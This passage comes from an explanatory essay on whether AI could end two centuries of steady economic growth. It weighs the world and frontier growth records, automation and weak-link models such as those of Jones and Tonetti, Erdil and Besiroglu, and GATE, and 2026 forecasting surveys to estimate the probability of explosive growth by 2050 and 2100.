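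The replacement forecast is the weak part. Karnofsky concedes that there are no very strong reasons to expect growth modes to follow a regular pattern, and Hanson's dates run from the 1960s to the 2160s. If Garfinkel is right, a large change in growth remains possible, but the record is no longer useful for dating it. Taking an outside view, he thinks the chance of at least one more jump in growth is above 50% because there have been two already, but he sets no deadline for it.

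### Davidson's three stories

Davidson adds an "ignorance story" to the standard story of steady growth and the explosive growth story. In this view, the growth rate has risen a great deal in the past and nobody knows exactly why, so forecasters should neither expect nor rule out another increase by 2100. Ruling it out requires rejecting every theory that makes it plausible, which is hard to do while admitting ignorance.

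That reasoning is persuasive against near-certainty, but it leaves a very wide range of outcomes possible. Someone who doesn't know why growth rose cannot rule out a long decline either, and Davidson considers stagnation highly plausible. The story also doesn't imply a particular probability of explosive growth, so one person who accepts it could put the chance at 2% and another at 30%.

Before considering theories of growth, Davidson would give both records some weight. For near dates he favors the standard story, because its data are more recent and of higher quality. The further away the date, the more weight he gives the explosive growth story, which draws on a much longer series.

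The rule makes sense for near dates, partly because the choice of record matters less for them. If world growth starts at 3% in 2026 and accelerates as fast as Roodman's B of 0.55 implies, it will be only about 3.9% in 2040, not far from ordinary forecasts. By 2075 it will be about 16%, while the frontier record implies roughly 2%. This assumes smooth acceleration. With a sudden jump of the kind Hanson describes, forecasts based on the two records could diverge much sooner.

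For distant dates, the better reason to use the world growth record is that a rare change has more time to happen, and only that record contains such changes. The shortness of the frontier record is a less convincing reason, because it covers about 150 years and a forecast to 2100 covers 74.

### Further objections from economists

Benjamin Jones thought 30% growth much less likely than Davidson did, for reasons that go beyond the choice between ratios and percentage points. He pointed out that income per person in the United States is about 100 times the minimum on which people can survive. At 30% a year, income would grow about 700-fold in 25 years, roughly seven times that historical increase. Most existing equipment would have to be replaced. Aircraft owners and pilots, for example, would see their investments and skills lose value, and would press governments to stop the change. Even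 now, most people live in countries that have not fully adopted existing technology.

He also argued that as one activity becomes more productive, others make up more of the economy. In 2018 a farmer with one combine harvester brought in 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours, yet farming has shrunk from about half of American output to a couple of percent. The price of computing has fallen by more than 30% a year, while overall productivity growth has, if anything, slowed. Economists call the activities that hold back the rest bottlenecks. If some tasks always resist improvement, we would expect the steady growth seen at the frontier, however good the technology is elsewhere.

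Davidson replied that large gains need not require new infrastructure. Some people already consume more than $1 million of goods and services a year, about 100 times the world average. If everyone reached that level in 18 years, income would have grown by 30% a year. So the goods already exist, although many are naturally scarce, such as houses in the best locations, and others consist of other people's work. On political resistance, Davidson argues that the rewards for removing obstacles would be enormous and that one country willing to remove them would be enough.

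Anton Korinek, another reviewer, suggested that an economy of AI systems might grow by 30% a year while the human economy trading with it does not. Whether that counted as explosive growth would depend on how much of the AI economy statisticians included in GWP. Dietrich Vollrath also commented on the report, and Davidson cites his book *Fully Grown* among the reasons to expect slower growth. He lists as an open question why economists give explosive growth much lower probabilities than he does.

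The Foundation for American Innovation essay, a later critique, offers another reading of the frontier record. It cites Thomas Philippon's finding that productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) rises by a constant amount each year, not a constant percentage. Productivity that starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year grows by 2% at first and by 1% fifty years later. The yearly gain increases only at rare breaks, which Philippon links to technologies with uses across the economy. He finds breaks in Britain between 1650 and 1700 and around 1830, and one in the United States around 1930, after electrification.

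If Philippon is right, the frontier has changed growth regime three times in about four centuries, and electricity did affect growth. That supports the view, drawn from the world record, that regimes change. But none of the three breaks brought growth close to 30%. The essay's forecast follows the same pattern. It expects AI to speed up growth for a time, perhaps dramatically, before growth settles at a somewhat higher rate than today's.

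The essay also disputes the theory behind the long acceleration, arguing that increasing returns within each business need not add up to increasing returns for the whole economy. A pizzeria that reinvests its profits can keep getting better at making pizza, but customers eventually want hamburgers, and better pizza ovens do little to help make them. This argument resembles Peretto's model, in which new firms absorb the gains from research. It would explain steady growth since 1870 better than it explains why growth rose before then.

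Potlogea and Ho (2025), writing for the research group Epoch AI in *AI and explosive growth redux*, saw no sign that the dispute was narrowing. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 2% to American output over ten years, which is under 0.2 percentage points a year. Forecasts at the other extreme put GWP growth above 30% a year.

### Arguments that depend on causes

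Some of these arguments hold no matter what caused growth to change. Population growth and catch-up growth are running out, 150 years of steady growth do not rule out another large rise in the growth rate, and the ancient data are too poor to support a precise date.

The argument from electricity and computers depends on why growth stayed steady, and American growth since 1870 is consistent with two explanations. If growth stayed steady because those technologies could not replace people, the record is weak evidence about AI that can. If it stayed steady because some essential tasks are always slow to improve, the record is strong evidence that AI will not change growth much either, unless it can do those tasks too.

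Using the world growth record to forecast when transformative AI will arrive has a similar problem. Davidson advises against trusting models such as Roodman's unless AI systems can replace human workers, because only then would extra output again produce extra labour, as it did before the demographic transition. A curve that applies only once such AI exists cannot forecast when people will build it. At most, it suggests how growth might behave afterwards, and it is a poor guide even to that if Garfinkel is right that one particular combination of trade, energy and research raised growth.

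## Could AI end the steady trend, and is there any sign of it yet?

Standard growth models imply that AI could end the steady trend if machines came to do nearly all the work people do now, because a growing economy could then build its own workforce. Economists disagree about how much the few tasks still done by people would slow growth, and about how soon machines will do those tasks too. American output per person was still growing at close to its old rate in 2026, which rules out only the most aggressive forecasts.

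### Workers that output can buy

Since the demographic transition, extra output has no longer produced extra workers. AI that can do a worker's job would restore this link, because a company with more money can buy more computers. Labour would again be an accumulable input, meaning that it grows when output grows. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) base their case for explosive growth on this mechanism in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, which reviews the arguments on both sides.

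The effect appears when the idea equation includes AI workers. The number of human researchers grows with population, regardless of output, while the number of AI researchers grows with the money available to pay for them.

1. Suppose society spends a fixed share of output on AI researchers. A 1% rise in output then buys 1% more researchers, which eventually raises the level of technology by λ/(1−φ) percent.
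2. Suppose machines also do all the production, so that output is A × K^β. Here K is the stock of machines and β shows how strongly output responds to more of them. A 1% rise in output pays for 1% more machines, which raises output by β percent.
3. A 1% rise in output therefore leads to a further rise of λ/(1−φ) + β percent. If the sum is above 1, each round of growth is larger than the last and growth accelerates. If it is below 1, each round is smaller and the effect dies away.

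Erdil and Besiroglu put the first term at about 0.32, based on the study by Bloom and colleagues. Growth accelerates if the sum of this term and β is above 1, so β must be above 0.68. If doubling the number of factories and machines doubles output, β is 1 and the sum is 1.32. Scarce land or energy would lower β, but β would have to fall by nearly a third to prevent the acceleration.

The same estimate implied almost no acceleration in the ancient world, but land matters much less to a modern economy. So an economy of AI workers could accelerate even if Garfinkel is right that the ancient economy did not.

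Today β is only about a third, which is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, and the sum is about 0.65. β would have to double to pass 0.68, which means machines would have to take over roughly half the work that people still do. That calculation assumes each task keeps its share of spending however cheap some tasks become, and much of the dispute is about whether this is true.

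### Growth from copying machines

Growth can also rise sharply without any increase in the number of ideas. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines can do everything people do, including building more machines. If each machine produces enough in a year to build half of another, society reinvests 40% of output, and 5% of machines wear out each year, then the stock of machines grows by 15% a year. If the machines also improve, the growth rate rises.

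Trammell and Korinek find this result robust, but they find the effect of automating research alone ambiguous. Extra AI researchers might raise growth a great deal if they can work on different problems at the same time, but growth could stay within its normal range if research depends on steps that must happen one after another.

The speed of copying depends on what an AI worker costs. In a second argument, Erdil and Besiroglu leave out technological progress and ask how cheap AI workers must be for output to grow by 30% a year. Their answer is

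cost per AI worker ≤ $150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7)

They estimate that an AI worker would cost about $15,000, based on 2023 hardware prices and an estimate of how much computing the human brain does. At that price a saving rate of 20% is enough, a normal rate for Western countries. The estimate assumes software as efficient as the brain and AI as productive as the average American worker. If an AI worker cost $50,000, the required saving rate would be about 46%. On the other hand, they assume hardware prices don't fall, and they find that delaying investment by a few years reduces growth only slightly.

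Natural resources would slow this process. Trammell and Korinek estimate the effect with the formula

output growth = growth of technology / (1 − capital's share of income)

because better technology raises output, which pays for more capital, which raises output again. With a capital share of a third, technology has to improve by about 1.3% a year for output to grow by 2%. If machines did all the work and landowners received 5% of income, the capital share would be 95%, and the same 1.3% would support growth of about 27%. Natural resources now earn less than 5% of income, and the share is not clearly rising. But the formula keeps the share fixed. If nothing could replace some resource, its owners' share would rise towards 100% and growth would eventually stop.

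Steady growth would also eventually make automation profitable, even if AI stopped getting cheaper. In Trammell and Korinek's model, a company builds a robot that can replace one worker once capital per worker exceeds a certain fraction of the robot's cost. Erdil and Besiroglu put the American capital stock at $70 trillion and the labour force at 165 million, or about $420,000 of capital per worker. With a capital share of a third, a robot that could do everything a worker does would then pay for itself at any price below about $850,000. A $10 million robot would become profitable after about 125 years of 2% growth, so steady growth could end the steady trend, though perhaps not this century.

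### Tasks that machines cannot do

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in a 2019 paper that AI continues more than 200 years of automation, from textile looms and steam engines to computers. They also emphasised the economist William Baumol's old observation that growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve", as Jones (2025) puts it. The Foundation for American Innovation's pizzeria example and Benjamin Jones's combine harvester example illustrate a similar point about whole industries, and it also applies to the tasks within a single job.

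Charles Jones calls these tasks weak links, after the idea that a chain is only as strong as its weakest one. His standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because rubber seals failed in cold weather. In his slides for a talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones also points to radiologists. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that medical schools should stop training them, yet there are more radiologists today and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job.

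Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a preliminary paper, turn the argument into numbers. They ask how much GDP would rise if machines did some tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost while everything else stayed the same:

new GDP / old GDP = (1 / (1 − share))^(σ/(1−σ))

The share is the fraction of GDP now spent on those tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If a task accounts for half of GDP and σ is 1/2, an unlimited supply of it doubles output, and further improvement in that task adds nothing. If σ were 1, the gain would be infinite.

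Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. The table applies their formula to software (about 2% of GDP), all cognitive work (which they put at a third), and 95% of the economy. The 0.61 row uses the default value in a model from the research group Epoch AI.

| σ | Unlimited software | Unlimited cognitive work | Unlimited output of 95% of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1% higher GDP | 19% higher | 3.6 times as high |
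| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 20 times |
| 0.61 | 3% | 87% | about 100 times |
| 0.75 | 6% | 3.4 times as high | 8,000 times |

The choice of σ matters enormously for most of the economy, but hardly at all for software. Even a 19% gain in output would add about 1.7 percentage points a year to American growth if it arrived within a decade, nearly doubling growth for that time. Spread over thirty years, it would add 0.6 points a year, and Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) predicts that changes of this kind will take a few decades. The post summarizes a 2026 essay by Charles Jones and was written by the managing editor of the journal that published the essay.

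The evidence for a low σ comes from past data. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2025 estimate by Alwyn Young of about 0.4–0.5 for substitution between capital and labour, and Trammell and Korinek agree that σ is no higher than 1 today. But Trammell and Korinek define transformative AI as AI that makes capital a much closer substitute for labour, so they would expect the old estimate to stop applying. Jones and Tonetti can answer that machines have completely replaced people in one task after another for generations, and that each time the remaining tasks limited overall output.

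### What earlier automation did to growth

Jones and Tonetti also estimate that 87% of the growth in American private-sector productivity between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if companies had automated no further tasks after 1950. Machines improve faster than people at the same kind of task, by at least 3 percentage points a year, so a country gains by moving work from people to machines.

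In their estimates, machines did 33% of tasks in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Growth in income per person did not accelerate over those years. This is a better argument for the frontier record than a list of famous inventions, because it links steady growth to machines replacing workers, which is what AI is supposed to do. It also weakens Besiroglu's reply to Clancy that earlier technologies could not fully replace a person, since they still replaced people in most tasks.

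The weakest step is measuring which tasks companies had automated in each year. Jones and Tonetti did this by querying ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, and they call the measurement "heroic". They also have to assume that, on average, companies automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first.

They simulate a future economy in which automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation. In one version, machines improve relative to people at the pace of the whole private sector since 1950, 3.6 percentage points a year. Growth in income per person rises only from 2% to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. In the other, machines everywhere improve at the pace of the computer industry, 9.5 points a year. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060.

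Both simulations depend on what happens to the last few tasks.

- If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes in either version.
- If some tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year. Examples might be running a kindergarten class or caring for someone with dementia.
- If people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, growth explodes in the computer version. In the private-sector version it levels off at 19% a year, but only after a very long time.

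In the private-sector version, the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. The eventual 19% growth rate is also uncertain, because the formula behind it makes growth proportional to population growth, which Jones and Tonetti set at 1% a year. If population grew 0.4% a year, the formula would give 7.6%, and if population stopped growing, it would give no growth. The UN's medium projection has world population shrinking by the end of this century.

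Jones and Tonetti warn that their numbers may change, and they already have. In Jones's slides from May 2026, growth in the computer version starts at 4.7% instead of 4.2% and rises faster.

### Models in which growth takes off

Potlogea and Ho describe the results of GATE, the model Epoch AI released in 2025 and the source of the table's 0.61. GATE combines a standard growth model with estimates of how computing power and better algorithms widen the range of tasks AI can do. In the model, growth passed 20% a year when AI could do only 30% of tasks, and 30% a year at 50–70%. Potlogea and Ho had expected explosive growth near full automation. They then added three obstacles: developers who capture only part of the value of their research, investors unsure how far automation can go, and workers who cannot move to new tasks. With these obstacles, growth was still 12% a year when AI could do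 40% of tasks.

Potlogea and Ho do not believe GATE's default run, in which the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. Growth is that fast partly because investment is so high. In the model, the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output, while the largest announced project, OpenAI's Stargate, was to cost $500 billion. Even with obstacles to investment included, the best amount is still about 15% of output. They take the gap between modeled and actual investment as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. It could equally mean that investors see difficulties the model leaves out, such as the slow spread of new technology and the need for robots, and Potlogea and Ho concede that the model may be wrong in ways investors can observe.

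*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several kinds of research that speed one another up. Better software, for example, speeds up chip design, and better chips speed up work on software. Better technology also raises output, which pays for more research. Growth accelerates if these two feedback loops together are strong enough to offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In the paper's simulation, fully automating software research, with 5% automation elsewhere, makes output infinite within six years.

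That calculation answers a different question from Jones and Tonetti's, in which unlimited software adds 1% or 2% to GDP. Jones and Tonetti hold everything else constant, so their software cannot improve research in other fields, whereas in the model by Davidson and colleagues such spillovers drive the growth. The disagreement is about how large these spillovers are. In an essay also called *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) doubts that better software helps other research much on its own, because people still have to decide which hypothesis to test. He argues that growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks do not change their result if automation advances fast enough.

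Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive growth, including regulation, scarce inputs and a preference for goods made by people. They find none decisive, often because critics don't say how much growth the obstacle would still allow. Regulation is one of the stronger objections, but preventing explosive growth this way would need lasting agreement between countries with strong incentives to break it. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but warn against confidence in that estimate because it relies on using models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them. Potlogea and Ho likewise reject putting the chance below 1% or above 99%.

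### A growth forecast that contains an AI forecast

The models differ less in their economics than in the AI they assume.

| Source | What the source assumes about AI | Growth that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | AI does an average worker's job for $15,000 | 30% a year if people save 20% of output |
| Trammell and Korinek | Machines do all work, land earns 5% of income | More than ten times today's rate |
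| Potlogea and Ho, with obstacles | AI can do 40% of tasks | 12% a year |
| Davidson and colleagues | AI does all software research and 5% of other tasks | Infinite output within six years |
| Jones and Tonetti, private sector | Automation continues at its past pace | 2.5% a year by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, computers | All machines improve as computers have | Infinite output before 2060 |

The last two rows come from the same model, fitted to the same history, and differ only in how fast machines are assumed to improve. In one, growth is still slow in 2075, and in the other it explodes before 2060. We can't learn from the growth record which rate of improvement AI will bring.

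Using growth trends to predict when transformative AI will arrive is therefore circular. To predict when growth will reach the 20–30% in Cotra's definition, a forecaster has to know when machines will be able to do most work, which is most of what the forecast was meant to find out. A forecaster who extends the 2% trend to 2100 assumes that such machines will not arrive or will not affect growth, and one who restarts the old acceleration from today assumes that they are already here.

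A growth model's date is not independent support for an AI forecast that the model already contains. Multiplying the even odds given by Erdil and Besiroglu by a separate probability that AI will arrive counts the uncertainty about AI twice. It is safer to ask separately when AI could do most work and how growth would respond if it did. The frontier record is relevant mainly to the second question, because it shows how a rich economy has responded to earlier automation.

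### Signs of an acceleration

Economic data could still help if an acceleration gave some warning. William Nordhaus, a co-author of the survey of growth forecasts, proposed seven tests for whether one is approaching, in a paper he circulated in 2015 and published in 2021. He reasoned that if computers can easily replace labour, falling computer prices should raise productivity growth, capital's share of income, and information technology's share of the capital stock. In American data to about 2014, the shares of capital and information technology were rising, but most of the other signs were missing, and Nordhaus concluded that an acceleration was not near.

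Capital's share of private-sector income, one of these signs, was 35% in 1950, 33% in 1975 and 2000, and 42% in 2023, according to Jones and Tonetti. If it kept rising as fast as it did after 2000, it would reach 68% around 2090. Growth starts to accelerate at that level in Erdil and Besiroglu's simplest model. The extrapolation to 2090 is crude, and capital's share can rise for reasons unrelated to automation, such as weaker competition between companies.

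The test would also miss some accelerations. In Jones and Tonetti's middle case, growth speeds up for decades while capital's share barely moves, because better machines lower the price of the work they do. Something similar has happened with computers. Jones points out that the chips people carry in their pockets now hold about 100 million times as many transistors as those of the early 1970s, yet information technology still earns only a few percent of American income. A rising capital share would therefore be a warning sign, but a steady one would be only weak evidence against acceleration.

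American output has recently grown by about 1.9% a year per person and 2.6% in total, in line with the trend. These figures count against the view that the whole economy is already improving at the pace of the computer industry, which would mean growth of more than 4% now. They are also far from GATE's default path. They provide almost no evidence for or against the slower version of Jones and Tonetti's simulation, in which growth would still be close to 2%.

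Estimates of AI's effect over the next decade are also too small to show up quickly. In Jones and Tonetti's summary, Acemoglu's estimate amounts to less than 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices of data and arrived at 0.7 points. After ten years, output would be about 1% higher under Acemoglu's estimate and 7% higher under theirs. A century of American data cannot rule out shifts of 0.2 or 0.3 points, so Acemoglu's estimate could be right without AI's effect being visible in the growth figures.

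Even a large contribution from AI could leave growth at 2% if the boost from rising education and research faded at the same time. In his slides, Jones suggests that electricity, engines and the internet may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI may be the latest invention to do so. Steady growth is therefore consistent both with AI doing little and with AI replacing a fading source of growth. Measuring AI's contribution requires an estimate of what growth would have been without it, and economists disagree about that.

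Charles Jones, the most prominent defender of weak links, does not expect steady growth to last forever. As of 2026, he thinks growth could explode, but slowly, and that AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after the American government's 2005 contest for them. Jones and Epoch AI's researchers both think explosive growth is possible, and differ mostly over whether it would take years or decades.

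### Why the frontier would pull away first

If AI raised growth, the growth rates of the frontier and the world as a whole would probably diverge at first and converge later. Unlike the twentieth-century acceleration, one caused by AI would begin at the frontier and then spread to the rest of the world.

The profitability of robots helps explain the delay. In Trammell and Korinek's model, a robot is worth building only if it costs less than a certain multiple of the capital available per worker. Where workers have a tenth as much capital as Americans, a robot would have to cost less than about $85,000, compared with $850,000 in the United States, because the workers it would replace earn much less. Foreign investors could build robots in a poor country, but they would earn more where wages are high. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so office work might change in many countries at about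 the same time. Factories, farms and construction would take longer.

Suppose American income per person grew by 10% a year while income elsewhere grew by 2%. The gap would double in about nine years. In Maddison's data, American income relative to the world average rose by only about 60% from 1870 to 1950, when the leader was also pulling away. The catch-up term in world growth would again be strongly negative. The 10% would hardly show in world output at first, because the United States produces a little under a fifth of GWP. If output grew by 10% there and 3% elsewhere, GWP would grow by about 4.3%, less than in 1950–73.

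World growth would rise later, as the American share of output increased and other countries adopted the technology. If Lucas's model of catch-up applied, the wider gap would let those countries grow faster than the leader for a time. But many poor countries have not followed that pattern since 1960, and a country whose main advantage is cheap labour could find it harder to catch up once machines did the same work for less.

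## How far does the choice move the probability of transformative AI by 2050 and by 2100?

Growth history alone can support either about a 1% or about a 99% chance of explosive growth by 2100, depending on which record a forecaster extends. If a forecaster is unsure which record to extend, the answer depends almost entirely on how much weight they give the accelerating models. Davidson's estimate of about 30% by 2100 comes largely from separate evidence about AI. Surveys from 2026 would raise one half of his calculation and lower the other.

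Under Cotra's definition, the chance of explosive growth can serve as an estimate of the chance of transformative AI, although the technology could arrive some years before the growth.

### A weighted average

A forecaster can combine the records by taking a weighted average of the forecast probabilities. The weights in this illustration are invented, but the forecasts come from the models and the survey.

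- Roodman's model, fitted to the whole world record, gives a 70% chance that growth passes 30% a year by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2065, according to Davidson. Extending the same distribution gives about 99% by 2100.
- The growth multiplier model, which starts from the actual growth rate, gives 10% by 2036, 50% by 2093 and 70% by 2200. Straight lines between those dates give about 20% by 2050 and 51% by 2100.
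- For the frontier record, the two curves matched to the survey of economists give a 0.4% and a 2% chance of average growth high enough to include a decade at 30%. A middle figure of 1% by 2100, scaled down for the shorter period, gives about 0.3% by 2050.

Suppose a forecaster gives these a weight of 20%, 30% and 50%. The averages are

by 2050: 0.2 × 70% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.3% = 20%

by 2100: 0.2 × 99% + 0.3 × 51% + 0.5 × 1% = 36%

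The table adds a forecaster who mostly trusts the frontier record and one who mostly trusts the world record.

| Weight on Roodman's model | Weight on the growth multiplier model | Weight on the frontier forecast | Explosive growth by 2050 | Explosive growth by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 80% | 7% | 13% |
| 20% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 36% |
| 40% | 40% | 20% | 36% | 60% |

The two accelerating models together get 20%, 50% and 80% of the weight in the three rows, and the probability of transformative AI by 2100 is between two-thirds and three-quarters of their combined weight in each. The frontier forecast contributes less than one percentage point in every row. Raising the frontier forecast's probability from 1% to 5% would add only two points to the middle row, while moving a tenth of the total weight from that forecast to Roodman's model would add ten.

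The choice between the two accelerating models matters most for 2050, by which Roodman's model gives a 70% probability of transformative AI and Davidson's gives 20%. Davidson thinks Roodman's dates are too early, because the model assumes that growth will jump straight back to its old curve. He thinks his own model's dates are too late, because it allows no return towards that curve. He considers his model's probabilities closer to what a reasonable person should believe if growth does tend to accelerate, but says he doesn't take the precise numbers seriously.

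### What fifty steady years do to the weights

As evidence comes in, a forecaster can use Bayes' rule to adjust the weights, multiplying the odds of one theory over another by how much more likely the evidence is under the first than under the second.

Imagine a forecaster in 1970 who gives even odds to two theories. In one, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, and in the other it stays steady. World growth then fails to accelerate for about fifty years. Suppose the chance of that was 20% under the accelerating theory, because bad luck can hold growth down for a long time, and 80% under the steady theory. Then

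new odds = 1/1 × 20/80 = 1/4

and the accelerating theory falls from 50% to 20%. In the middle row of the table, the weights would change from 20%, 30% and 50% to 8%, 12% and 80%. The chance of explosive growth would fall from 20% to 8% by 2050, and from 36% to 15% by 2100.

The 20% is a guess, and a strict reading of Roodman's model would make it much smaller. Davidson reports that world output in 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019 was each time below the 30th percentile of what the model predicted. If those were four independent draws, the chance of all four being so low would be 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. Using 0.8% instead of 20% in the calculation lowers the probability of the accelerating theory to 1%.

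That is too harsh, partly because the four dates attracted attention only after growth was already known to be low. The draws also don't look independent. Roodman found that since 1960 each observation has come lower in its predicted range than the one before. A lasting cause would explain that pattern better than a series of unlucky draws, and the slowdown would be less improbable under a model that allowed for lasting causes.

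A forecaster who gives the accelerating models a 50% weight in 2026 has presumably already considered the past fifty years, and should not count that evidence twice by lowering the weight again.

### When the pause has a known cause

Fifty years of steady growth are weaker evidence against the accelerating theory if that theory can explain why growth stopped accelerating. If the demographic transition was the cause, steady growth afterwards is about as likely under the accelerating theory as under the steady one. If the chance is 80% under both, for example, even odds between the two theories stay even.

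A forecaster who is less sure about the cause should update a little. Take a 75% chance that the demographic transition explains the steadiness, which is close to the probability Davidson gives to population growth as the ultimate explanation for the steady period. The chance of the evidence under the accelerating theory is then

0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65%

and the theory falls from 50% to 45%, instead of to 20%.

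The fall in fertility is a fairly good explanation for the theory's failed forecast, because birth records show the decline independently of any growth statistics. The explanation still deserves some suspicion because it was added after the forecast failed.

Most of the update would be restored if acceleration ended because new ideas became much harder to find. Davidson tested this explanation in several growth models. In these models, growth would have kept accelerating through the twentieth century if rising output had continued to increase the population, even with ideas as hard to find as they actually were. The demographic transition would also have ended the acceleration even if ideas had been considerably easier to find. He concludes that the transition was probably the decisive factor but thinks it reasonable to remain uncertain. The cause matters because AI workers would replace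 the missing people but would not by themselves make ideas easier to find.

The demographic explanation preserves the theory but not its predicted dates, because the old curve would apply again only once output could be turned into more workers. A forecaster who gives the theory a 45% probability therefore has to multiply that by the chance that AI arrives by the date in question, not by the 99% from Roodman's curve.

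### How Davidson reached his figures

Davidson splits the question into two probabilities instead of averaging the two growth records. In his main text, he puts the chance of developing sufficiently advanced AI in time for explosive growth this century at more than 30%, and the chance that explosive growth follows if so at more than a third. Multiplying them gives his headline figure, a more than 10% chance of explosive growth this century.

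An appendix gives best guesses instead of these lower limits. Growth counts as explosive there only if GWP per person grows by more than 30% a year for more than ten years, starting before 2100.

1. He asks what level of AI would be enough, and settles on a "virtual worker" that can do any task a top human employee could do remotely. He thinks such AI would soon produce the necessary robots as well.
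2. It would have to exist by 2080, to leave two decades for growth to build up. Cotra's estimate of when enough computing power will be affordable gives 70% by then, which he lowers to 50%. He takes 45% from a survey of AI researchers, whose answers averaged about 30% or 60% depending on the wording of the question, and 15% from his comparison with past technologies. With weights of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, the average is 44%, which he rounds to 45%.
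3. He starts with 80% confidence in theories in which growth comes from new ideas, since these imply that such AI would cause explosive growth. He raises this to 90% because some other theories imply the same, then cuts it back to 80% because no model has been tried in an economy where machines can replace all workers.
4. He gives a 25% chance that some unexpected bottleneck prevents explosive growth. That leaves 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%.
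5. Multiplying 45% by 60% gives 27%. The 2% chance of explosive growth without such AI adds about one point, and he rounds the total to 30%.

Davidson says he would have put the chance that growth follows at about 75% if he had not broken it into steps, and that on another day his total could be as low as 15% or as high as 60%. He gives about 40% to average growth in income per person below 1.5% a year, about 25% to growth in its recent range, and about 8% to a long period above 5% that never becomes explosive.

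The next table keeps his other figures and changes only the chance of sufficient AI by 2080.

| Estimate of sufficient AI by 2080 | Probability | Resulting chance of explosive growth by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's comparison with past technologies | 15% | 11% |
| Davidson's combined estimate | 45% | 28% |
| Cotra's best guess | 70% | 43% |
| Cotra's high estimate | 90% | 54% |

The estimates of when AI will arrive do not use the growth records. The records do affect the 60%, because the long acceleration is one of Davidson's main reasons for trusting idea-based theories. His result is close to the middle row of the weighted average, but mostly by coincidence, because the two calculations share very little.

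### Forecasts from AI evidence in 2026

Newer forecasts put more probability on advanced AI than Davidson did in 2021. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of AI experts and a group of forecasters with strong records in April and May of that year. It asked them when most panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system could cost at most five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

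The median expert gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100. If it does, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these chances by 80% gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Drawing a straight line from there to 80% in 2100 gives about 69% by 2080. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

With 69% in place of his 45%, Davidson's method gives about a 42% chance of explosive growth by 2100. The result for 2050 depends heavily on the delay between AGI and explosive growth. If the delay were five years, AGI would have to arrive by 2045. The survey implies about a 31% chance of that, and multiplying by 60% gives a 19% chance of explosive growth by 2050. If the delay were two decades, AGI would have to arrive by 2030, which is far less likely. Using 69% is also generous, because few companies would replace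 a worker with a system that costs five times as much.

The same panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale of technologies. Experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, which includes electricity, 24% to level 9, which includes farming, and 11% to level 10, which includes the rise of humans. They therefore considered AI as likely to be comparable to electricity, which left American growth steady, as to be at least as important as farming, which changed world growth. However, the scale measures impact on society, so a high rating does not imply a particular growth rate.

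Economists' direct forecasts of growth also cast doubt on Davidson's 60%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed 69 leading economists between October 2025 and February 2026. The median economist forecast American GDP growth of 2.5% a year in 2050. The working paper of the same title compares this with typical long-run forecasts of 1.7% from government agencies and private forecasters.

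The economists also considered a scenario in which, by 2030, AI outperforms all software engineers, runs companies as well as a highly competent chief executive, and controls robots that do nearly all household and factory work. They gave it a 14% chance. Even in that scenario, their median forecast for growth in 2050 was 3.5%, with an 80% range from 1% to 7%. Several doubted that a developed economy could sustain growth of 10% or more, because none ever has.

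These economists were applying the frontier's record of steady growth to the period after advanced AI. If only 2% of such AI breakthroughs led to explosive growth, instead of 60%, the 69% chance of AGI by 2080 would add little more than 1 percentage point to the chance of explosive growth by 2100. The same AI forecast therefore implies a chance of about 1% under the steady-growth reading of history and 42% under the accelerating-growth reading. The economists' range does not settle which reading is right, because it excludes the highest 10% of outcomes.

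The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts a much narrower and earlier milestone, the arrival of an "automated coder", meaning AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. Within about three months, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the project's dates then became slightly earlier. An automated coder could speed up AI research without replacing workers elsewhere, so the 2028 date is not a forecast of explosive growth.

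### What growth history can add

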